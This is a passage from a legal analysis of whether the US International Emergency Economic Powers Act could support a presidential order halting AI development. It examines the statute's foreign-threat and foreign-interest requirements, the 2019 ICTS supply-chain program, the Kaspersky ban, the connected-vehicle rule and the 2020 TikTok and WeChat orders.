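# US emergency economic powers over American technology firms, and whether they could support an order to halt AI development

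## What the emergency powers law allows, and why it is proposed as a way to halt AI

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 US law that lets the president restrict economic transactions that have a foreign element after declaring a national emergency. It is the usual legal basis for American sanctions, such as freezing a foreign government's assets. Since 2019, presidents have also applied it to technology, restricting which foreign equipment American firms may use, where they may invest and who may see their data.

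It is uncertain whether a president could go further and use IEEPA to order an American AI company to stop training a model. Congress wrote the law for threats from abroad, but the company and its data centers would be in the United States, and the danger might lie in the model itself. An "AI halt" here means a government order that a developer stop training, running or releasing a model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on catastrophic AI risk, gives one reason for wanting such a power: international agreement is slow, so it may be easiest for the United States to halt first, which would gain time and show other countries that it was serious. No statute explicitly gives an official this power, so anyone who wants a halt before Congress acts has to find the authority in an existing law, and IEEPA is broad and quick to use.

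### From the Trading with the Enemy Act to IEEPA

IEEPA descends from the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 to control dealings with enemy powers during the First World War. Section 5(b) of that act gave the president control over foreign exchange and over transfers of credit and property between the United States and other countries, but not over credits for transactions carried out wholly within the United States. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service guide, traces how that limit was later removed.

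In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt, in his first act as president, cited section 5(b) to suspend all business at every American bank for four days. The country was at peace and the transactions were mostly domestic. Herbert Hoover's attorney general had considered the same idea shortly before and saw only a "shoe string" of legal authority for it. The suspension had no firm legal footing until three days after Roosevelt's order, when Congress ratified it and extended section 5(b) to any national emergency the president declared, after 38 minutes of debate in the House. The bank holiday is the closest parallel to an AI halt in this family of laws, because a president used a statute about foreign enemies to stop the ordinary business of a whole American industry.

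Later presidents left old emergencies in force and used them for new purposes. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson limited American companies' investments abroad to protect the balance of payments, relying on an emergency that Harry Truman had declared over Korea in 1950. In the 1970s a Senate committee found four emergencies still in force, the oldest declared by Roosevelt. A House committee called the 1917 act "essentially an unlimited grant of authority".

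Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which set a common procedure for all emergencies. Congress then confined the 1917 act to wartime and, through IEEPA, gave the president a smaller set of powers for peacetime emergencies. The Senate committee wrote that these powers would not include authority to regulate "purely domestic economic transactions". At least one provision reflects that limit. The 1917 act had reached domestic banking, but IEEPA covers bank transfers only to the extent that a foreign country or national has an interest in them, so a president could not use it to repeat Roosevelt's order.

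The Senate committee's sentence is probably the best legislative history against a domestic AI halt. But a committee report is not law, and the word "purely" limits what the sentence covers. A defender of the halt would answer that no large AI company's business is purely domestic.

Presidents have expanded their use of IEEPA over time. Casey and colleagues count 69 emergencies declared under it by January 2024. Of these, 39 were still in effect, and the average emergency had lasted nearly nine years. A later tally in The New York Times' *What is IEEPA, the Law Trump Used to Levy Tariffs?* puts the total at 77. The first targets were foreign governments. From 1990, presidents also declared emergencies over activities without naming a country, such as weapons proliferation and later terrorism and hacking. In 2001, George W. Bush extended the law's use to American citizens in an order on the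 Western Balkans. Earlier orders of this kind had frozen the property of "foreign persons", but his omitted the word "foreign", so citizens could be targeted too.

### Declaring an emergency, and ending one

A president can declare an emergency without a vote in Congress, but must send the declaration to Congress at once, publish it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and specify which statutes he or she means to use. IEEPA also requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", to report why the circumstances amount to a threat from abroad and which countries the measures concern, and to report again every six months. A new threat requires a new declaration.

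An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Renewal is nearly always a formality, but in June 2012 the Obama administration missed the deadline for an emergency about Russian enriched uranium and had to declare a new one four days later.

Ending an emergency against the president's wishes is much harder. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress do it by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and doesn't go to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes of this sort were unconstitutional. Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. The Cato Institute concludes that the president "gets to do what he wants" unless a supermajority of Congress stops him. If a president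 declared an emergency to halt AI, 34 senators could keep the emergency in force by voting against an override.

In Donald Trump's first term, Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared to build a border wall, but it could not override his veto, according to TribLive. That emergency was not based on IEEPA. As of January 2024, no emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 had ended without the president's assent.

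Only the president can make the declaration. On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency", but as Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, his statement did not change the law. Sanders was asking for a statute, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar had announced in September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) says the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill was still in committee when he spoke, and no vote followed.

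Even if a president had given the same speech and signed an emergency declaration, most of the speech's grounds would not have justified using IEEPA. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that the speech cited harms including damage to the economy, job security, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. An American company could cause all of these harms to Americans without any foreign involvement.

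### The main clause, piece by piece

The obstacle to such a declaration is the first section of IEEPA, which the Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) reproduces in *International Emergency Economic Powers*. The president may use the act only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's economy, foreign policy or national security, and the threat must have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" (the foreign-threat requirement). The president may also use the powers only to deal with the threat named in the declaration.

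Once there is a valid emergency, the president's main power comes from 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(1)(B). The president may investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost anything a person can do with property, including acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. The president may also block a dealing while an investigation is under way. Either the person or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction. It must also be property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" (the foreign-interest requirement).

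The law lets the president prohibit the "use" of certain property, which could include an American lab's use of a particular cluster of chips for training. If the lab and the cluster are both in the United States, they are under US jurisdiction. The order would then depend on whether a foreign country or national has an interest in the cluster, and on whether the threat comes in substantial part from abroad.

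The threat from abroad and the foreign property interest are separate conditions, and meeting one does little to meet the other. If a foreign investment fund owns part of the lab, the president can at least argue that a foreign interest exists, but the fund's stake does not make the lab's model a threat from abroad. Hackers who try to steal the model for a foreign government are a threat from abroad, but the attempt gives them no property interest in it.

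Much of IEEPA's appeal to advocates of a halt is that it covers property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest", and Congress set no minimum share. Courts would have to decide how small an interest is enough.

The clauses on either side are less useful for a halt. One covers foreign exchange, bank transfers in which a foreigner has an interest, and the movement of currency and securities across the border. A president might use it to cut a lab off from foreign money, but not to stop a training run that Americans had paid for. The other, which Congress added after the attacks of September 11, 2001, allows outright confiscation, but only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only of property belonging to foreigners who had a part in the hostilities or attack.

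### Exceptions and penalties

Congress put four things beyond the president's reach, whether the president acts "directly or indirectly":

- Personal communications, such as letters and telephone calls, are exempt if they transfer nothing of value.
- Donations of things like food, clothing and medicine to relieve suffering are exempt, though the president can override this exception, for instance on finding that the gifts would seriously impair the response to the emergency.
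- Imports and exports of information and "informational materials" are exempt in any format, apart from certain exports already restricted under other laws.
- Transactions that ordinarily go with travel, such as buying goods for personal use abroad, are exempt.

The exception for information matters most for AI. Congress added it in 1988 and updated it in 1994, with books, films and news feeds in mind. Nobody has settled whether it covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Because the exception concerns imports and exports, it would do more to protect a lab that publishes its weights or serves customers abroad than one training a model inside a single American data center.

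The penalties are heavy enough that a lab would be unlikely to test an order by ignoring it. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties apply whether or not the violation is willful. Congress capped them at $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the Treasury adjusts the fixed sum for inflation. It has been $377,700 since January 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation*. The White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* called off the next increase because a government shutdown had left the office without October 2025 price data. The fixed sum hardly matters for an AI company, since the maximum penalty for a forbidden $500 million contract for computing power would be $1 billion.

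IEEPA also releases people who comply with an order from any obligations the order prevents them from meeting, and no court can hold them liable for acting on it in good faith. A lab that stopped a training run on the president's instruction would therefore have a defense if its cloud supplier or customers sued. If the government relied on classified information to defend the order in court, it could show that information to the judge without showing it to the lab.

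### The argument for a halt

The case for using IEEPA against an American lab runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules made under IEEPA already bind American firms, including in what they buy, where they invest and whom they let see their data.
2. The foreign nexus in those rules (the connection to a foreign country or person that brings a transaction within the law) can be thin.
3. The leading American AI labs have foreign investors, foreign staff, foreign customers and foreign-made chips.
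4. So an order to halt would be only a short step beyond what presidents already do.

The emergency powers law indisputably binds American firms, and the AI labs' foreign connections are easy to find. It is unclear how much more the government would need to justify an order halting AI development.

The argument has two gaps. First, a rule about a firm's dealings with foreigners does not restrict the rest of its business. If a president barred a lab from selling subscriptions abroad, the lab could still train models and sell them to Americans. To support a halt, the foreign connection would have to bring all of the lab's activity under the law. Second, the premises address only foreign connections and omit the requirement of a foreign threat. A lab with investors in thirty countries could still pose an entirely domestic danger.

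The published proposal closest to this argument tries to fill the second gap. It appears in *The White House*, a chapter of a 2024 report that the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote with the legal group Governing for Impact. The chapter proposes that the National Security Council prepare a memorandum on AI emergencies and explore whether the president could prohibit "certain transactions or payments" related to "run away or dangerous AI models" that train or run on foreign-made semiconductors. On this view, the prohibition might still reach a domestic developer, because dependence on foreign chips might give the model a source substantially outside the United States.

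This reading seems weak. The statute requires the threat to have a foreign source, but the chapter applies that test to the model. If foreign components were enough, nearly any harm done with a computer would count as a foreign threat. The chips may not satisfy the foreign-interest requirement either, because a manufacturer does not ordinarily keep a property interest in a chip it has sold and been paid for. The chapter does offer the idea for discussion and says that it needs further vetting. It also quotes the Congressional Research Service's finding that no president had used IEEPA for a policy "primarily domestic in effect", along with its note that some scholars think the interconnected world economy would probably make such a use permissible.

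A president would have a stronger case if the order cited a threat that really is foreign, such as a hostile state stealing model weights. But the remedy would then be hard to justify, because the government would have to explain why dealing with foreign theft required an American company to stop its own research.

### What lawyers have made of the idea

The most thorough survey of the president's options is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum by Bullock and colleagues. They asked whether the government could build a full oversight regime for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, without new legislation, and their short answer was "no". Such a regime would track and license the hardware, the creation of models and their spread.

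They nevertheless listed IEEPA among five authorities that looked "particularly promising" for parts of the job, after the Defense Production Act (a Korean War law for steering industry toward national defense) and export controls (the licensing rules for sending goods, software and technology abroad). Their proposed use of IEEPA was much milder than a halt. A president could set safety conditions on cross-border transactions. Foreign companies would have to take certain precautions before selling an AI model in the United States, and American labs would have to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. An American lab could avoid the evaluations entirely by giving up its foreign customers. They warned that even these conditions depend on how courts read the exception for information, and they declined to estimate the odds that any of the five authorities would survive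 a lawsuit.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that no federal agency has authority to impose "upstream restrictions on frontier AI" and that Congress would have to act.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are blunter about IEEPA. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a compulsory review of new frontier models before release, they named three laws it might try. They said that two of them, IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934, "can be dismissed fairly easily" because using them would require a strained reading that courts would probably reject. Their doubts presumably apply more strongly to a halt, which would burden a lab far more than a review. But their view of IEEPA is more an informed prediction than an analysis, because they gave the law only a couple of sentences, for brevity, and did not work through its text.

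The 2024 memorandum's main example of IEEPA being applied to AI, a requirement that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, came from a Biden executive order that Trump rescinded in 2025. In 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline for everyone. The department relied on export controls, and Bullock and colleagues had thought new uses of these "likely in the near future". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Center for American Progress, which two years earlier had urged the White House to explore its emergency powers, complained that Trump had taken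 control of frontier releases "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress".

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers whether the government could have used IEEPA instead of export controls and finds that option "even shakier" for three reasons. First, the exception for informational materials might protect the models. Second, the emergency that Trump declared in 2019 over technology supply chains was aimed at imports from foreign adversaries, not at what American companies send abroad. Third, the Treasury has no equivalent of the letter that lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on one company overnight. The third reason is the weakest, because it concerns the Treasury's existing procedures and not the president's power. IEEPA lets the president act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise", which could include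 an order to a single firm.

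## Banning foreign technology from American products: the supply-chain program

In 2019, Trump declared an emergency over technology supply chains. The program based on it probably reaches deeper into American companies' own operations than any other IEEPA program. It lets the Commerce Department forbid a company in Ohio to install, sell or even use a piece of software, when the company, its computers and its customers are all in the United States. An AI halt would also restrict work inside the country, so supporters of a halt have good reason to look to this program for a precedent.

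### The 2019 order and the rules under it

On May 15, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13873, citing IEEPA among his authorities. In the order, which the Federal Register (2019) published as *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, he found that foreign adversaries were "increasingly creating and exploiting vulnerabilities" in information and communications technology and services (ICTS). He defined the threat as the "unrestricted acquisition or use in the United States" of ICTS designed, made or supplied by anyone under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. The order defines a foreign adversary as any foreign government or private foreign person responsible for a long pattern, or serious instances, of conduct that significantly harms American national security. It bars Americans from acquiring, importing, installing,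 using or otherwise dealing in such technology if the secretary of commerce finds that the transaction poses one of several risks.

An American company installs and uses the product at home, but the threat comes from abroad because a hostile government could order the foreign supplier to plant a flaw in the product or hand over the data it collects. The supplier's role therefore satisfies IEEPA's foreign-threat requirement. If an American lab developed a dangerous model through its own research, the government could not point to such a supplier.

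Commerce took years to turn the order into a working program. It proposed rules in November 2019, issued an interim version on January 19, 2021, and added provisions on apps and other internet-connected software in 2023. It issued its first ban in June 2024, five years after Trump signed the order. In July 2024 it moved the rules to Part 791 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and in December it published a final rule, which took effect on February 4, 2025. A president who wanted to halt AI development quickly could act sooner, because IEEPA does not require rules before an order. But an order issued without an established procedure would probably be easier to challenge in court.

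### Which transactions Commerce can review

Before Commerce can restrict a transaction, it must show that the rules cover the transaction, that the technology has a link to a foreign adversary, and that the risk is serious enough.

The rules cover a transaction if it involves a person or property under US jurisdiction and was under way or completed on or after January 19, 2021. It must involve a technology on a long list, which includes data hosting, internet-connected software, advanced computing, semiconductors and artificial intelligence. It must also involve property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest of any nature whatsoever, whether direct or indirect", including an interest in a service contract. Using the technology counts as a transaction, so an American lab's training run would probably qualify if, for example, the lab licensed some of its software from a foreign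 company.

One commenter objected that this wording would cover deals in which a foreigner had only a tangential stake. Commerce did not deny this, but replied that a tangential stake would not justify a review unless the technology also came from someone linked to a foreign adversary. So Commerce treats IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement as very easy to meet and relies on the adversary link to limit the program.

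The final rule recognizes four kinds of people and organizations with that link:

- anyone who works for a foreign adversary or acts on its orders, or does so for someone whose activities the adversary directs or mostly pays for;
- any citizen or resident of an adversary country who is not also a US citizen or permanent resident;
- any organization with its headquarters, main place of business or incorporation in an adversary country;
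- any organization anywhere that a foreign adversary owns or controls, including one where any of the people or organizations above could decide important matters through votes, board seats, contracts or other means, whether or not they use that power.

Technology also counts if one of them operates, maintains, repairs or updates it.

Most American labs would fall outside the program because they lack the required link to a foreign adversary. Investors in Japan or the United Arab Emirates do not create that link, because neither country is on Commerce's list of adversaries. Commerce can add to the list, and it refused commenters' requests to exempt treaty allies or set a procedure for additions. It could even list a private foreign company, but not an American lab, because the executive order requires an adversary to be foreign.

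Read literally, the definition gives an adversary link to a Chinese citizen who works at a San Francisco AI lab on a temporary visa, and so to the code that person writes. When commenters raised the issue of foreign employees, Commerce answered that employing an adversary's nationals would not by itself trigger a review. That answer appears only in the preamble, the explanation that precedes the rule's text, so a later secretary might try to read the definition more strictly. Commerce also wrote that it could review dealings in software that an American company developed with an adversary-controlled entity, if those dealings might pose a serious risk. This is about as close as the program comes to covering a product of American research.

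The adversary link comes from the executive order, not from IEEPA. A president could sign a new order that dropped the link and kept the broad definition of a foreign interest. But the new order would still have to meet IEEPA's foreign-threat requirement, which the ICTS program meets through the adversary link.

The risk test would do little to protect a lab. A transaction meets the test if it poses an undue risk of sabotage to American communications technology, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an "unacceptable risk" to national security or the safety of Americans. A secretary who believed that a model could help people build weapons could easily find that it posed the last of these risks.

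### From the first finding to the final order

The secretary can open a review on his or her own initiative, after a referral from another agency, or based on information from private industry. Once the secretary has assessed that a transaction meets the tests, he or she must notify other agencies at least 21 days before issuing an initial determination. The agencies have 21 days to comment, but the secretary can proceed even if they object. The initial determination explains why the transaction meets the tests, gives the factual basis without classified information, and proposes either a ban or conditions.

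Commerce normally sends its initial determination to the parties, but if a product has a great many American users, it may send the determination only to the supplier. An American company could therefore lose the right to use a product it depends on without being individually invited to object.

An objecting party has 30 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can request up to 30 more days. It may dispute the facts, argue that circumstances have changed or offer remedies. The secretary then seeks the other agencies' agreement to a final determination and can treat silence as consent after 14 days. If everyone uses the full time allowed, these periods add up to 86 days, or 116 with the extension, not counting the investigation. The secretary has 180 days from serving the initial determination to finish but can extend the deadline at will.

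The secretary can depart from this timetable after finding that following every step would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm" to national security. Commerce noted in the Federal Register that it had never delayed a transaction during a review.

The final determination bans the transaction, allows it, or allows it on conditions negotiated between the firm and Commerce. These might limit who can update a product or where its data goes. If the firm breaks them, Commerce can ban the transaction. The interim rule had mentioned "the least restrictive means necessary", but a commenter pointed out that the wording seemed to make this optional. Commerce removed the phrase, so the secretary now orders whatever he or she considers necessary.

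The secretary therefore has wide discretion over the remedy, but only after finding a link to a foreign adversary. That discretion is weak evidence that Commerce could restrict a company with no such link.

### How Commerce defends the program's breadth

In the preamble, Commerce briefly explains its legal authority. It says that Trump declared an emergency and delegated his IEEPA powers over it to the secretary of commerce, and that presidents renewed the emergency every year. It then quotes IEEPA's main clause, which covers the "use" of property.

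Commenters sent 33 letters about the interim rule, and many thought it vague or too broad. They wanted Commerce to define terms such as "transfer", exempt whole industries, and cover only transactions with a "strong nexus" to the United States. They warned that companies might avoid harmless deals for fear of a later ban. Commerce clarified some terms but declined to narrow the program, calling its scope "appropriate and necessary". The interim rule had covered certain products only if they had more than a million users or sales. Commerce widened the final rule by dropping that threshold, because software on the computers of a few officials could be more dangerous than a popular game.

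Commerce defended the rule's breadth mainly by pointing to its own restraint. It said each of its reviews so far had concerned a single supplier's products, and that broad coverage let it find the source of a risk without disturbing everyone else. That reasonably describes its past reviews, but it doesn't limit what Commerce could do next. Commerce estimated that the rule could affect between 268,000 and about 4.5 million firms and cost them between $238 million and $20.3 billion a year.

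Some commenters asked Commerce to apply the word "use" only to goods and services delivered to American consumers, which would have excluded research and testing. Commerce refused, and this was its most important refusal for AI. On its reading, Commerce could order an American lab to stop training on chips from a Chinese manufacturer, even if the lab never released the model. A training run that depended on those chips would have to stop, but the lab could restart it on American chips because the order would apply only to the equipment.

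Some commenters suggested that "importation" might include exports, but Commerce replied that it covers only bringing foreign technology into the United States. Its definition of "dealing in" similarly emphasizes technology coming into the country. These definitions also weigh against using the program to order a halt, because they do not fit a model that Americans develop and sell abroad.

These are the government's readings of its own power, and a court would not have to accept them.

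### The Kaspersky ban

Commerce first used the program to ban a product in June 2024, when it issued its first final determination under the 2019 order, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky (Morrison Foerster, *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS "Final Determination" Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the program, named Kaspersky's American subsidiary, Kaspersky Lab, Inc., in its *Final Determination* and extended the ban to the subsidiary's parent and affiliates. American incorporation did not protect the subsidiary, because a Russian company controlled it.

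The law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *BIS Prohibition on Kaspersky Products*, gives two deadlines. From July 20, 2024, Kaspersky could not make new agreements with US persons for the products on Commerce's list. From September 29, it could no longer provide updates or run the Kaspersky Security Network, its cloud service, in the United States. Antivirus software soon stops being useful without updates, so the September deadline effectively ended the product for existing customers too.

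From September 29, US persons also could no longer resell the software, build it into their own products, or license it for either purpose, according to LexBlog. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that people and businesses that kept using the software would face no legal penalties but would bear the security risk themselves. The executive order covers "use", so Commerce presumably could have tried to ban use too.

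The resale ban is the part of the Kaspersky precedent that best supports a halt. An American-owned shop in Denver could no longer sell a copy of Kaspersky's software to a customer in the same city. The foreign-interest requirement was probably easy to meet, because software companies, unlike chipmakers, usually license their products and keep the underlying rights. But the shop could still sell any other antivirus program, and a company that had built Kaspersky's software into its own product could replace it and keep selling the product.

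Only Kaspersky lost its whole American business. Kaspersky (2024) announced that it would gradually close its US operations and eliminate its positions there. Commerce did not need to order the closure, because its ban had left the company almost nothing to sell or maintain in the country. An order banning every transaction in a lab's models could have the same effect without mentioning training. IEEPA has already supported an order of that kind, but only against a company under Russian control.

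### The connected-vehicle rule

In January 2025, Commerce finished a rule for an entire industry, restricting Chinese and Russian technology in two systems of passenger vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. The rule restricts both hardware and software in the vehicle connectivity system, which lets a car communicate by radio using parts such as cellular modems and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules. It restricts only software in the automated driving system, which can do all of the driving for a sustained period, at least in some conditions.

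The software restrictions start with the 2027 model year and the hardware restrictions with the 2030 model year, according to *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Carmakers may not knowingly import vehicles with the restricted software or sell them in the United States. The definition of covered software includes IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement, so the rule does not cover software that an American company wrote and owns without any foreign involvement.

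Carmakers and hardware importers with covered products must send Commerce a declaration of conformity each year, at least 60 days before the first sale or import. The declaration certifies that they have checked their supply chains and are not knowingly breaking the rule. This is a precedent for requiring an American company to certify something to the government before it sells an American-made product to Americans. A similar rule for AI might require labs to certify that a new model contained no Chinese code, but it would not give Commerce a reason to block a model for being too capable.

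The rule is strictest for carmakers under Chinese or Russian control. From the 2027 model year, they may not sell vehicles with connectivity hardware or covered software in the United States, which in practice excludes almost any modern car. The ban applies even if they build the car in an American factory and buy every restricted part from American suppliers. It depends on who controls the company, because a foreign government could give that company orders after the sale. This suggests that a president could use IEEPA to keep a Chinese-controlled AI lab in California out of the American market, regardless of where its model's components came from. The rule gives much less support for excluding a lab that Americans control.

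Even a small foreign connection can bring a car under the rule. Ma reported that Ford develops the software for its Lincoln Nautilus SUV in the United States but installs it in China, where it builds the car, and therefore needs approval to keep selling the car to Americans. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) noted that some of the affected models had been on sale in the United States for years. Ford expected to start importing the 2027 model in January. On December 1, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still listed Ford among the carmakers that had requested authorization.

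The Nautilus supports the argument that a thin foreign connection is enough, since an American company wrote the code. But the car is also imported from a country that Commerce treats as an adversary, so Commerce can rely on both a foreign threat and a border crossing. Ford could avoid the problem, at some cost, by building the car elsewhere.

### What happens when a carmaker finds Chinese code

Suppose that an American carmaker is preparing a 2028 sedan, which it will build in Michigan. Its engineers find that a driving module from a German supplier contains code by a software company in Shenzhen. They would have several things to check:

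1. They would look at what the module does. If it keeps the car in its lane while the driver watches the road, it is not an automated driving system, and the rule does not restrict its software unless the module also handles the car's communications. If it can drive on a highway without supervision, the rule applies.
2. They would look at the kind of code. The rule leaves out firmware, the low-level code that operates a piece of hardware. It also leaves out open-source software, unless a company has modified it for its own product and kept the changes private.
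3. They would find out when the Shenzhen company last worked on the code. The carmaker can keep code that was finished before March 17, 2026, as long as no Chinese- or Russian-linked company has maintained or changed it since.

If the code is still a problem, the German supplier can rewrite it, or the carmaker can switch suppliers or leave the feature out. The carmaker can also ask Commerce for a specific authorization, which might come with conditions on who can update the software. It then files its declaration and sells the car.

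The factory need not close. The carmaker can keep building its other models, and even any version of the sedan that doesn't use the module. Replacing the code could be expensive and might delay the launch, which is a burden on an American company. But under the rule, the carmaker always has a legal way to make and sell a car that does the same things.

An AI lab under a comparable rule would remove the Chinese chips or code from its training system and then train an equally powerful model. Changing suppliers wouldn't help under a halt, because the government would be objecting to the model itself. This is probably the largest difference between the ICTS program and an AI halt, and it would remain even if the government cited more foreign connections.

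### The program in late 2026

Congress may soon put the vehicle restrictions into a statute. On December 3, 2026, the Select Committee on the CCP announced that members of both parties and both chambers had reached a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act (*Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). The draft would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026). Stumpf reported that the ban would last at least 15 years and that the House would vote the following week, with a two-thirds majority needed (*America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). As of December 4, neither chamber had passed it (IANS, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked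 vehicles*, 2026).

Commerce's rule restricts imports and sales, and the bill would also ban manufacturing. That difference matters for an order to halt AI development, since training a model is closer to making a product than to selling one. The bill's sponsors may have wanted a complete ban that a later president couldn't withdraw, so their proposal doesn't establish that IEEPA could not support a ban on production. But it shows what clear authorization from Congress would look like, and no equivalent exists for AI.

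In January 2026, Commerce dropped planned rules that could have blocked imports of Chinese drones, including DJI's (PetaPixel, *US Commerce Department Withdraws Proposed Restrictions on Chinese-Made Drones*, 2026). DroneXL (2026) attributed the decision to diplomacy before a planned meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. In February, The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the administration had also shelved restrictions on Chinese data-center equipment, on electric trucks and buses, and on routers from the company TP-Link. Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026) also linked the pause to Trump's efforts to improve relations with Beijing. A president who wanted a trade deal could just as easily drop an AI halt issued under the same kind of authority.

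The government also has little need for IEEPA when it has more specific laws, as it does for drones. The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, banned new models of foreign-made drones in December 2025, and DroneXL reported that the ban stayed in place after Commerce withdrew its plan. In August 2026, Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones and their parts under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, a separate law on imports and national security, according to DLA Piper (2026).

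The data-center plan came closest to affecting AI development. Commerce's rulemaking docket had listed a proposed rule on cloud and data-center products from suppliers under certain foreign control, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Such a rule could force an American lab or its cloud provider to replace Chinese equipment, which could slow a training run but would not prevent it.

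Commerce could also use the program against Chinese AI models. The rules name artificial intelligence, and a developer headquartered in China has the required link to a foreign adversary. An order like the one against Kaspersky could stop American cloud companies from hosting such a model and American software companies from building it into their products. Models with freely downloadable weights would be harder to block, because copies would already be on American computers and the developer might have little further involvement with them. Commerce could try to invoke its power over "use", but it would have to show that the developer still had an interest in the copies. A successful order would still leave American labs free to train and release their own models, and it would remove some of their competitors.

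A company has no administrative appeal against a Part 791 ban, but it can ask the secretary to reconsider or go to court. The best-known court tests of the 2019 emergency declaration came from Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat, which relied on the declaration but did not go through the Part 791 procedure. A lawsuit over a ban on antivirus software or car parts would be of limited help in deciding whether the government could halt AI development, because the government could defend the ban by pointing to a Russian or Chinese supplier, without having to explain how an American company's own research could be a threat from abroad.

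## The 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat, and how courts stopped them

On August 6, 2020, Trump signed orders against two Chinese-owned apps, the short-video app TikTok and WeChat, which combines messaging, social media and payments. He relied on the 2019 supply-chain emergency instead of declaring a new one. Courts blocked the resulting bans before any of them took effect. Their rulings are probably the best evidence of how judges react when a president uses IEEPA to shut down a digital service that many Americans use.

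### What American firms could no longer do

Trump (2020) argued in *Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok* that TikTok collected data such as users' locations and browsing histories, which the Chinese Communist Party might obtain through the app's owner, ByteDance, and use for blackmail or spying. His other main concern was that the party might use the app for censorship and disinformation. He prohibited transactions involving ByteDance's interests but left the secretary of commerce to decide, 45 days later, which transactions the ban covered. He made similar findings about WeChat and its owner, Tencent.

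Commerce released its lists on September 18. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Identification of Prohibited Transactions To Implement Executive Order 13942* (2020) barred anyone under US jurisdiction from providing five kinds of support for TikTok in the United States:

- distributing or updating the app through an app store;
- hosting it on servers;
- delivering its content through networks that keep copies close to users;
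- carrying its internet traffic under direct contracts;
- using its code or functions in other software or services.

TikTok's app-store ban was due to start on September 27 and the other four bans on November 12. For WeChat, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Identification of Prohibited Transactions to Implement Executive Order 13943* (2020) listed the same five services and added a sixth, transferring money through the app to or from people in the United States. All six bans were due to start on September 20.

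Commerce applied the bans only to dealings between businesses, so users faced no penalty for sending messages or posting videos. But the apps could not work for long without their suppliers. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said publicly that WeChat would, for all practical purposes, be shut down in the United States.

A president could try the same method on an AI lab by forbidding cloud companies to serve it. But the 2020 lists did not ban development. Commerce exempted wages and any work on apps for use outside the United States, so TikTok's American staff could have kept improving the app for foreign users. Each ban also depended on ByteDance's or Tencent's involvement, and most American labs have no such owner.

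On August 14, Trump also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations, in *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd* (Federal Register, 2020). That order relied on a different law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, oversaw it. The rulings on Commerce's lists left the order in place, but the possibility of a sale became important in court.

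### WeChat and free speech

On September 19, a day before the WeChat bans were due to start, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked all six nationwide in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020). Commerce withdrew its list of the bans before formally publishing it.

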